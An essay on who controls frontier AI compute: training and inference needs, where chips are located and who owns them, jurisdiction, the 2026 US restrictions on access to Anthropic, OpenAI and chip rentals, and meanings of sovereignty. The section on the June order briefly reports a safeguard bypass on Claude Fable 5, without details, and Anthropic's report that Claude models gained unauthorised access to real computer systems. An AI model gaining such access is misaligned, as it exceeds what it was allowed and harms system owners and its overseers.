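# Who should control frontier AI compute and training capacity: national, international or shared control

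## Frontier compute, who holds it and what it means to control it

Frontier compute is the specialised chips, data centres and electrical power needed to train and run the most capable AI models. Roughly three-quarters of it is in the United States, and a few American companies own most of the world's supply. China is a distant second. Middle powers, meaning states with substantial resources and influence but without frontier AI capacity comparable to theirs, rent compute from foreign firms or build it on a much smaller scale.

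As governments and businesses come to rely on these models, who should control the machines has become a political question. Under national control, a single state controls compute through ownership, operation or law. Under international control, a body open in principle to all states would own, cap or supervise it. Under shared control, a limited group of states pools compute and divides the voting rights over it. Officials often debate these options in terms of "AI sovereignty", which has several incompatible meanings. Which arrangements are possible depends on what the machines do, where they are and who can switch them off.

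### What a training run needs

A modern AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text, images or other data, and the chips compute the model's prediction of what comes next, measure the error, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce it. This repeats over trillions of words, and later rounds reinforce good answers and completed tasks. The weights stay fixed once training stops. Inference is running new input through the finished weights to get answers or work.

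Training is hard mainly because it takes so much arithmetic, which engineers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known figure, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 came out in 2025, and Epoch estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so newer models have probably taken more. Nvidia's H100, the chip analysts use as a standard unit, can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. Grok 4 therefore took roughly 40,000 chip-years. One standard server, which holds eight H100s, would need about 5,000 years to do that much computation, while 100,000 H100s could do it in about five months.

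The chips exchange results constantly during a run, so they need very fast connections and mostly have to sit close together in data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes warehouses that use as much power as small cities, the largest of which go from empty land to operation in under two years. One of them, the New Carlisle site that Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, had the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s in the first half of 2026, with 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. A single training run draws less power than such a site can supply, but still over 100 megawatts, according to Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*. Electricity on this scale is scarce enough to determine where developers build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Distance is becoming less of an obstacle, as Google DeepMind has already trained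 models across several campuses. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that runs may outgrow the power limits of any one place.

According to estimates in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. A country that wanted to build a frontier model would have to pay for more than the final run, which is the smaller part of the work. In 2024 most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development went to experiments, according to a note to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and other laboratories show the same pattern. Training capacity, the ability to produce a new frontier model, therefore means owning or renting enough compute for many attempts. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that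 one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already repeat GPT-4's training 23 times a month. Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts the biggest American technology companies' 2026 spending on compute clusters at some $670 billion, about 2 per cent of US GDP.

Besides money and land, a training run on this scale needs engineers who can keep it going when chips fail, and researchers who know which experiments are worth the electricity. These people tend to go where the machines are. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* raises the concern that developers in countries without AI data centres leave to work elsewhere.

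### Running a model someone else has trained

The finished weights are a file, and anyone can copy a file. To produce one token, a word or part of a word, the chips perform about two operations for each weight the model uses. For a large model that uses 100 billion weights per token, the eight-chip server that would have needed five thousand years to train Grok 4 could in principle produce some 16,000 tokens a second. Memory traffic keeps the real rate well below that, but still high enough to be useful. The file must also fit in the server's memory. A trillion weights stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, and eight H100s hold 640.

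A state with a copy of the weights and a few servers can run a model it could never have trained, on its own premises and for its own officials. The hard part is getting the weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with enough chips can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells the model's answers over the internet, so its customers hold neither the weights nor the machines.

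"Modest compute" is modest only relative to training, however, and the amount needed grows with the number of users. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. It had around a billion users and split its compute that year roughly evenly between inference and research. That is roughly 900 H100s per million users, or 9,000 for a country with ten million users. The estimate is crude because it applies a whole year's split to year-end capacity, and software agents that work for hours use far more compute than a person asking questions. Hardware is getting better at handling agents, though. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference at 4.6-fold in a year, against 2.6-fold for compute in general. Nine thousand H100s would be a serious purchase, though only a little over 1 per cent of the capacity at New Carlisle.

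The state can adapt its copy of the model to its own language or laws with a small amount of further training, but the copy does not give it access to newer models. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the gap between the state's model and the newest ones will widen until somebody gives the state a newer one.

### Where the machines stand and who owns them

Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so analysts can use customs records to trace where they go next. The newest figures based on this method, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, show that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had ended up in the United States by October 2026, and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成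 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on the same release. China's share is higher, at about 18 per cent, when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because export controls leave Chinese buyers more dependent on less powerful chips.

Older figures of about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China still circulate widely. They date from May 2025, when Epoch AI added up the performance of the computing clusters in its database, which holds only the clusters that researchers have found. The Federal Reserve (2026), whose staff used the database, warns that the Chinese data cover verified systems and are a lower bound. The 15 per cent and the later 10 per cent come from different methods, so the difference between them does not show that China's share declined.

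China's share is smaller still when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with Google alone holding about a quarter. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any one of the leading American firms. This count leaves out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute, within a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents, so 5 per cent is about a million, and adding the smuggled chips raises China's share to about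 8 per cent. That closes most of the gap with the customs-based figure.

The companies that use frontier compute often don't own it, and are often based in a different country from the owner. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data centre, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a rival of SpaceXAI, as the user. According to the same list, Stargate UAE, an Abu Dhabi site owned by the Emirati company G42 and used by OpenAI, will grow to the equivalent of two million H100s by the start of 2028. At Sines in Portugal, the British firm Nscale owns the data centre and Microsoft uses it. Portugal, Britain and the United States could each defensibly be said to have the compute at Sines, even without considering where the chips come from.

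The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition increasingly limit construction in the United States while China and the Gulf states build. That may prove right, but shipments in 2026 did not yet provide evidence of it.

### The Oxford census

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the places where customers can rent AI chips, regardless of how many chips each place has. In the first census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins examined the websites and customer interfaces of three large American and three large Chinese cloud companies as they stood in October 2023. They recorded which Nvidia chips were offered in each "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres near a named city. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101, in 30 countries, had chips suitable for AI. They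 also interviewed ten people from policy, research and the cloud companies.

Countries can be sorted into three groups by the type of public cloud AI chips they host. Compute North countries host chips recent enough to be relevant for training, while Compute South countries host older chips better suited to inference. The Compute Desert, which is most of the world, hosts none.

A later census by the same researchers added three European providers, for nine in total. ITPro reports that it found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators, the general name for such chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had hardware for training and nine had hardware suited only to inference. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

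The figure of 24 is not a count of countries that could train a frontier model. The census includes any cloud region that rents out the right type of chip, whether it has a few hundred or a few hundred thousand, and cloud companies keep the quantities highly confidential. The later census therefore found similar numbers of AI-equipped regions in the European Union (27), China (22) and the United States (26), although their computing power differs enormously. The count also omits private clusters, such as those of Meta and SpaceXAI, which include some of the largest sites in the world. The census is good evidence of where a local university or start-up can rent suitable chips without sending its data abroad, but on full training capacity it mostly shows which countries have none.

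### Location, ownership and chip supply

The Oxford work's more lasting contribution is a test for "compute sovereignty", a term governments had begun to use without saying what would count as having it. *人工智能计算主权*, a Chinese reposting of Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu's paper on the subject, divides it into three levels: how much AI compute is located in a country, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the vendors that supply the chips.

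A country can do well on one measure of control over compute and badly on another. In the census, 33 countries host at least some AI compute, but only the United States, China and a handful of European countries host compute owned by domestic companies, though the census excludes small local providers. Chip supply is more concentrated still. Nvidia supplied most of the accelerators in the census, and Taiwanese plants produced the vast majority of them. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power within China, but Epoch expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. American chips also depend on a Taiwanese company to fabricate them and on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can make.

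The Oxford paper argues that the right level depends on what the government wants. Bringing data centres onto national territory makes supply more secure but uses local electricity, water and land. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says a state can pursue independence in some parts of the AI supply chain while staying dependent in others. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether passing at any level gives a government any control.

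Liu and Turobov (2026) write that neither having an AI firm's headquarters in a country nor having AI activities on its soil establishes government control by itself. Their *AI supply chain country report*, a Cambridge survey of 47 countries and territories, records the two separately. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place there. Vietnam shows the reverse pattern, with one position through its own firms and four on its territory.

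### Legal command over the operator

The Oxford test omits law. A data centre's operator, the company that runs the machines or sells the cloud service, answers both to the state where it has its headquarters and to the state where the building stands. International law recognises both claims. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction, the legal power to command, over conduct within its borders, and the nationality principle gives it jurisdiction over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad.

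Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how far the nationality principle extends. They recorded who operated 775 existing and planned data-centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, using data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies ran 18 per cent of the projects. Weighted by investment, a stand-in for computing capacity, the American share was 48 per cent, and 56 per cent among projects with a reported AI purpose. Chinese operators accounted for 5 per cent of the investment, and non-Chinese domestic operators for 11 per cent.

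These numbers are rough because the authors found the projects by searching public sources, Chinese projects are under-reported, and a dollar does not buy the same computing power everywhere. They could not identify an operator for projects holding 36 per cent of the value, so the true American share of the sample could be anywhere from 48 to 84 per cent. They also classed as operators some firms, such as Equinix, whose main business is renting out space and power for other companies' machines. Such a firm can lock a customer out but cannot run the customer's servers. Even after allowing generously for these problems, a large part of what other countries count as their own infrastructure is subject to American command.

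Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever in the world they store it. The best known is the American CLOUD Act of 2018. These laws let a government see what is on the machines. To stop a service or deny it to certain customers, the government needs other instruments, such as export controls and sanctions, which can also bind the operator. Richardson and colleagues take up an earlier proposal that cloud companies keep records, check what AI developers say about their use of compute, and act as enforcers. This appeals to the US government because an operator can act on chips that left the country years ago, when export licences no longer help.

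A legal claim still falls short of control. Several governments may claim the same machines, and whether any of them can impose its rules depends on its means of enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between the states. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that the host state is in the stronger position because it can enforce its rules on the spot, while foreign law is hard to enforce from a distance and other states may contest it. Their argument is right about inspections and fines but less convincing about shutdowns, since staff at an operator's headquarters can remotely cut off a data centre in another country.

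### Four powers

Ownership, location, chip supply and jurisdiction are all sources of control. Control itself consists of a party's abilities, four of which are worth distinguishing.

- The power to use compute is the ability to run one's own work on it.
- The power to direct it is the ability to decide what the machines do, including how much time goes to whose work and whether they train a new model or serve an old one.
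- The power to exclude is the ability to refuse others access in the first place.
- The power to withdraw is the ability to end access that somebody already has.

Lawyers divide ownership into separate rights in much the same way and for the same reason, since different people can hold different rights. A cloud customer uses compute but directs nothing beyond its own account. A regulator may be able to stop buyers from getting machines that it has no means of running itself.

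A state has more at stake when a supplier withdraws access than when it refuses access at the outset, though the same contract clause may cover both. A state refused at the outset can make other plans, but one that loses access after its hospitals and tax offices have come to depend on it has no time to do so. This is why the US restrictions on foreign access in 2026 alarmed even governments on good terms with Washington.

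A state that wants to use a data centre needs the operator, the host, the operator's home government and the power company to cooperate, or at least tolerate the use, because any one of them can stop it. Adding a new owner or a new law can therefore give a state another way to stop the machines without making its own use of them any safer. Very few states have secure use, meaning use that nobody else can withdraw.

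### Who holds which power in four cases

The table applies the definition to four arrangements that governments tend to describe with the same vocabulary.

| Arrangement | Use | Direct | Exclude | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-owned data centre in France | The company and its customers | The company, within French and US law | The company; either government, by legal order | The company; the US government, through the company; France, at the site |
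| State-owned cluster with imported chips | The state | The state, within any licence terms on the chips | The state | The state at once; the supplier's side slowly, through parts, software and replacements |
| State-owned cluster on foreign soil | The owner state, while the host allows it | The owner state, within the host's law | The owner state against other users; the host against the owner | Either state, at once |
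| Downloaded open-weight model on local machines | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Whoever runs it, within what training built in | Nobody, as to the weights; the owner, as to the machines | Nobody, as to existing copies; the developer, as to future versions |

The French state can inspect and tax an American company's data centre in France, forbid certain uses of it and, as a last resort, send in the police or cut the electricity. None of these powers would keep the machines running if the company, or the US government acting through it, wanted them off, because a cloud service depends on staff, passwords and software updates that control of the building does not provide. If the two governments gave contrary orders, the company would probably obey the United States, where its executives and most of its assets are. American cloud companies now sell "sovereign" versions of their services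 to customers worried about this. A survey of these offerings by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found real gains in domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local running of models, though the offerings often change the form of dependence on the foreign provider without ending it. Each contract has to be checked clause by clause to see whether it transfers the power to withdraw the service or only changes where the data is stored.

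A state that owns its cluster and runs it with its own people is in a much stronger position, even if every chip comes from abroad. Humain, the Saudi AI company, planned a first phase of 18,000 Nvidia processors as part of a build-out of up to 500 megawatts. Once such chips are installed, and provided they contain no remote lock, the supplier cannot easily take them back. It can still refuse spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips, and the effect is slow but large. Epoch finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a cluster that matches the record when it opens has one-sixteenth of the record computing power 28 months later. Refusing new chips therefore takes away a state's training capacity long before it takes away inference.

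China has experienced a version of this. When tighter American controls paused official exports of Nvidia chips, Chinese companies kept using the ones they had and Huawei made up part of the loss, but China's share of the world's compute, counted by owner, still fell. In November 2026 Epoch estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If this happened to the only country with a substantial chip industry outside the American supply chain, a smaller state should expect to fall behind faster.

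Putting a state-owned cluster on foreign soil reverses the French case. The owner has the staff and the passwords, while the host has the land, the grid connection and the police. France and the United Arab Emirates have announced a joint investment in a one-gigawatt campus in France, and the Emirates will be in this position to the extent that Emirati investors own machines there. The owner can decide day by day what the cluster does and who may use it, and can shut it down from home, but it cannot stop the host from shutting it down too. A treaty could grant the site immunity similar to an embassy's, which would make interference unlawful and bring consequences for the host, but would not make it physically harder. For a small country with expensive electricity, the arrangement may still be a good one if the host has more to lose from breaking its word than from keeping it.

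The downloaded model differs from the other cases because control over the machines is separate from control over the weights. The state has the same control over its machines as any owner of imported chips. Nobody can exclude others from using the weights or recall the copies. The developer may have attached licence terms, but these are close to unenforceable against a government running the model on its own premises. The state can use this model securely for as long as its hardware lasts, but it has no say over whether the developer publishes the next one. It can also direct the model broadly by retraining it on its own material, although behaviours and gaps from the original training may survive in ways that are hard to detect.

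## The US restrictions on foreign access in 2026

Users keep access to a closed model only as long as its developer and the developer's government allow it. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. Over the next five months it limited the launch of another company's model, asked American developers to withhold new models from British safety testers, and restricted which customers foreign data centres may serve using American chips.

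### The order of 12 June

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the models as versions of the same system. Mythos was for a chosen group of organisations, while Fable was for the general public and had more safeguards.

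The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A company with hundreds of millions of users can see roughly where each one connects from, but it has no record of their citizenship. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users, as Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so within hours it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models remained available. Those who lost access included the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, which had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before the launch.

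Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a fuller account, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said that a company both sides trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials a way round Fable's safeguards, which he thought serious enough to speak of a cyber weapon. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls when it refused. Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow technique that exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass.

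Outsiders could not determine how serious the fault was, but the general worry was reasonable. Anthropic expected someone to find a universal bypass eventually, and on 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The ban by nationality is harder to defend, because it shut out friendly safety testers. Rozenshtein also points out that keeping foreign staff away from the models could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

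The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the two were still in court. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) records the resulting suspicion that officials were singling the company out. If that suspicion was even partly right, foreign users lost access because of a domestic dispute they had no part in.

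### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The bureau had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. The ban did not fit well with the law that Lutnick cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he relied on a regulation about military intelligence users from particular countries, yet the ban applied to foreigners from all countries. He also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology.

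A deeper problem is that export law covers things a company sends abroad, while a Fable user receives only answers and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. American law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but that rule still requires someone to release the technology. The bureau had long classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as release.

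Commerce's best reply is that access to a model leaks the technology through distillation, in which outsiders ask the model a huge number of questions and train their own on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. In response, the Harvard Law Review essay compares models to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

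Rozenshtein suggests the order could also rest on treating particular dangerous answers as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was in dispute. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, because existing law had not traditionally covered it. On these arguments, the order probably exceeded the regulations, at least for people using the models over the internet. A ban on sending the weights abroad would have been much easier to justify legally.

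The order's legal weakness did little to help foreign users, because Anthropic complied before arguing against it. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June, eleven days after the models became unavailable. Export controls are difficult to challenge in court because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from the statute under which courts usually review federal agencies. A challenger has to argue instead that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

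### How access came back

G7 leaders met at Evian in France within days of the order, and Trump and Lutnick were both there on 17 June. Allied governments therefore had an early chance to raise it with them in person. The first relief came nine days later and went to organisations in the United States.

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. The list includes more than 100 US-based companies and federal agencies, according to Bove. Everyone else remained under the ban, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the new letter did not ease the restrictions on Fable. The French government, for example,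 still could not use Mythos 5, even though a French engineer at an American company on the list could. Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time and to reimpose licensing, according to The State of AI's *US Clears Anthropic to Bring Back Mythos 5*.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. Bove reports that in return, the company agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models before release, assign research teams to the government's concerns, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of bypasses. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had been about Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

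In June, the US government had the company withdraw access, without giving foreign states notice or a hearing. Those states could complain to Washington, move to another model or wait. Americans also objected to the procedure. Trump had issued an executive order on 2 June setting up voluntary cooperation on new models, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the compulsory approval system that the order had disclaimed, with even less process. Anthropic made a similar complaint. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statute with clear rules for such decisions.

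### The limits on GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. The offices wanted time to build a system for testing the security of new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on 26 June, the day access to Mythos 5 was partly restored, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

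This was a use of the power to exclude. It was less targeted than the June order because most American customers also had to wait, but it was harder to contest. OpenAI had agreed to a request, so there was no licence decision to appeal, and a foreign government could hardly claim to have lost access it had never had. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that even Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, warned that restricting access would undercut Trump's strategy of winning the AI race through innovation.

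The arrangement may not have been entirely voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that both companies would need government approval for the lists of partners that receive their most advanced models. A White House official said that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part by choice. But OpenAI's main rival had just lost its two best products for refusing a request, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

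### Britain's safety testers

Since the British government set up the AI Security Institute in 2023, leading developers had voluntarily let it test models before release. In September 2026 Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1. Then, on 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering the models launched that week.

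US officials wanted to secure American systems before partners received the model, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help whoever has it first. Asked why, a senior official told Politico it was "because they're American companies", and said the government had the same policy for every new frontier model. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report, and that Anthropic said it was working with Washington to extend access to international partners as quickly as possible.

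As with GPT-5.6, Washington used its power to exclude by making a request that nobody could appeal. The request also ended an arrangement that Britain had relied on for three years, so to the institute it felt more like having access withdrawn. The loss was fairly narrow, since British officials can presumably use a model like anyone else once it is on general sale. They lose access before release, when testers can still get faults fixed before the public, including criminals, has the model. They also lost all access, for the time being, to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to a set of US organisations.

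On 11 October 2026, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that developers could again share models early without displeasing the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and says the restored access also covers Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London, so if the earlier request also applied to it, its parent company's American nationality mattered more than DeepMind's own location.

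Access does not seem to have stopped Britain from arguing for regulation. The day after the report, Narayan was due to say in a speech that the leading laboratories could not be left to regulate themselves. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had recently told the United Nations that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Trump, by contrast, thinks American developers should largely police themselves. But the institute's early access still depends on Washington's permission, as it did before September.

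### Chinese customers and foreign data centres

The fourth restriction concerned remote access to advanced chips. The United States already limited the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in data centres elsewhere, and Chinese developers were training models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it wanted to stop companies using remote access to get round the limits on physical shipments. This reason is sound given the aim, because a limit on sales alone leaves a large gap when training capacity can be rented.

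According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips have needed a licence since 19 November if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the data centre is. Operators that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

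"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s, counted across linked data centres. Repeating the training of Grok 4 on that many chips would take more than fifty years. The rule therefore covers many ordinary business customers as well as frontier developers, though it exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media.

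The restrictions exclude Chinese companies, or withdraw access from those already renting. Washington has also taken over part of the host countries' power to direct how the machines are used. A Malaysian company may own its chips and keep them in its own building, but it now needs American permission to start renting 750 of them to a Chinese customer. The rule applies to such changes of use even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Even if American inspectors never visit, an operator that wants the next generation of chips has a strong reason to comply.

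Commerce also added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if their suppliers report the transactions. Chips going to Malaysia therefore need a licence if a Malaysian company will use them, but not if an American company will. The exemption gives these countries a reason to let American firms run their data centres.

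Singapore's ministries said they were studying the measure, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) reports that the government also defended the country as a trusted business hub, said it did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' laws, and took up the details with US authorities. Affected companies can apply for licences, and anyone can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027. The US Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) lists import restrictions and trade blacklisting among the possible penalties.

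According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), Reuters linked the rule's timing to political pressure on Lutnick over reports that his department had ignored chip smuggling. Reuters also noted that the rule came just as Trump set off to meet President Xi.

### Speed and recourse

The restriction aimed at China gave more warning than the one that cut off US allies. Data centres with Chinese customers got 90 days and a chance to comment, while a ministry in Paris using Fable 5 had at most a few hours in the middle of a Friday night. The difference comes from the legal instrument used to cut off allies, the "is informed" letter. Commerce designed it to take effect quickly because a shipment could leave the country during a delay. When the letter is applied to a service already in use, users have no time to find a replacement.

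Washington may well use such a letter again. In the November rule, Commerce deleted the only entry on its control list that covered model weights, which dated from the Biden administration and had never been enforced. Without a standing rule for models, a future restriction would probably have to be another letter or request.

The US government quickly reversed two restrictions on close allies, ending the June order after eighteen days and dropping its request about the British testers within weeks. Both reversals came through negotiation, and neither gave foreign governments a right to notice or a hearing before future restrictions. The chip licence requirement also affects a treaty ally, Thailand, but it has no end date.

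No public service abroad is known to have failed during the June shutdown. Fable 5 was new, Anthropic's older models stayed available, and other companies' models were available too, so most users could switch to a slightly worse model. A government would find it much harder to cope with an order covering all of a company's models after spending years building its services around them, and nothing close to that happened in 2026.

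## Political self-determination: what it is and who holds it

A foreign ministry that lost Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lost a useful tool, but whether its country's people also lost some of their power to govern themselves depends on what that power is. Political self-determination is a people's standing to decide its own laws, institutions and common affairs. The UN Charter names it as a principle, and the two human rights covenants of 1966 grant it to "all peoples", who may "freely determine their political status" and pursue their own development. Lawyers agree that it entitled colonies to independence, but much else is disputed, including how to define the "self", as Stilz (2015) points out in *Decolonization and Self-Determination*. At a minimum, a people is a group whose members share or claim political institutions and regard running them as their own business.

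Self-determination is different from sovereignty, which traditionally means a state's supreme authority over a territory. A people can decide much of its common life without a sovereign state, as Quebec does inside Canada, and people who live in a sovereign state may have no say in how it is run. Forming an independent state is one way for a people to run its affairs, but many peoples want something else. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2005) observes in *Self-determination as non-domination* that almost no Indigenous people seeks to secede, although almost none believes it has full self-determination.

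Self-sufficiency is also different from self-determination. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) uses "independency" to mean not depending on another's will, and avoids "independence" because it suggests not depending on anything. A country that buys chips from a dozen competing sellers depends on trade but not on any one seller's will. Even if a country makes all its own chips, the public may have no influence over what the government does with them.

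### Four meanings of sovereignty

The political scientist Stephen Krasner found that states use "sovereignty" to mean four different things. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) applies these four meanings to AI. One of them, "Westphalian" sovereignty, is named after the peace treaties of 1648, which traditionally mark the start of the modern system of states.

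| Sense | What a state has | Compute example |
|---|---|---|
| International legal | Recognition by other states, and so the ability to make treaties with them | Taiwan packages nearly all advanced AI chips but would struggle to join a treaty on compute, because most states do not recognise it |
| Westphalian | Freedom from outside authority on its territory | Malaysia has had less of this since November 2026, when its data centres began to need American permission to take on large Chinese customers |
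| Domestic | Effective control inside its borders | A government can find every large cluster in the country, inspect it and ration its electricity in a shortage |
| Interdependence | Control over what crosses its borders | The United States has not managed to stop smugglers getting Nvidia chips to China |

A state can have only some of these. Even the United States, which has more power over compute than anyone else, does not fully have the last one.

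The policy term "AI sovereignty" covers all four and more. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) contrasts a "harder" version, in which every component is domestic, with a "softer" one, in which a government keeps some leverage over the suppliers it depends on. Companies use the term for running AI on their own premises. Chile and Taiwan are funding their own open-source models, citing cultural autonomy, while France and Brazil are strengthening their regulators.

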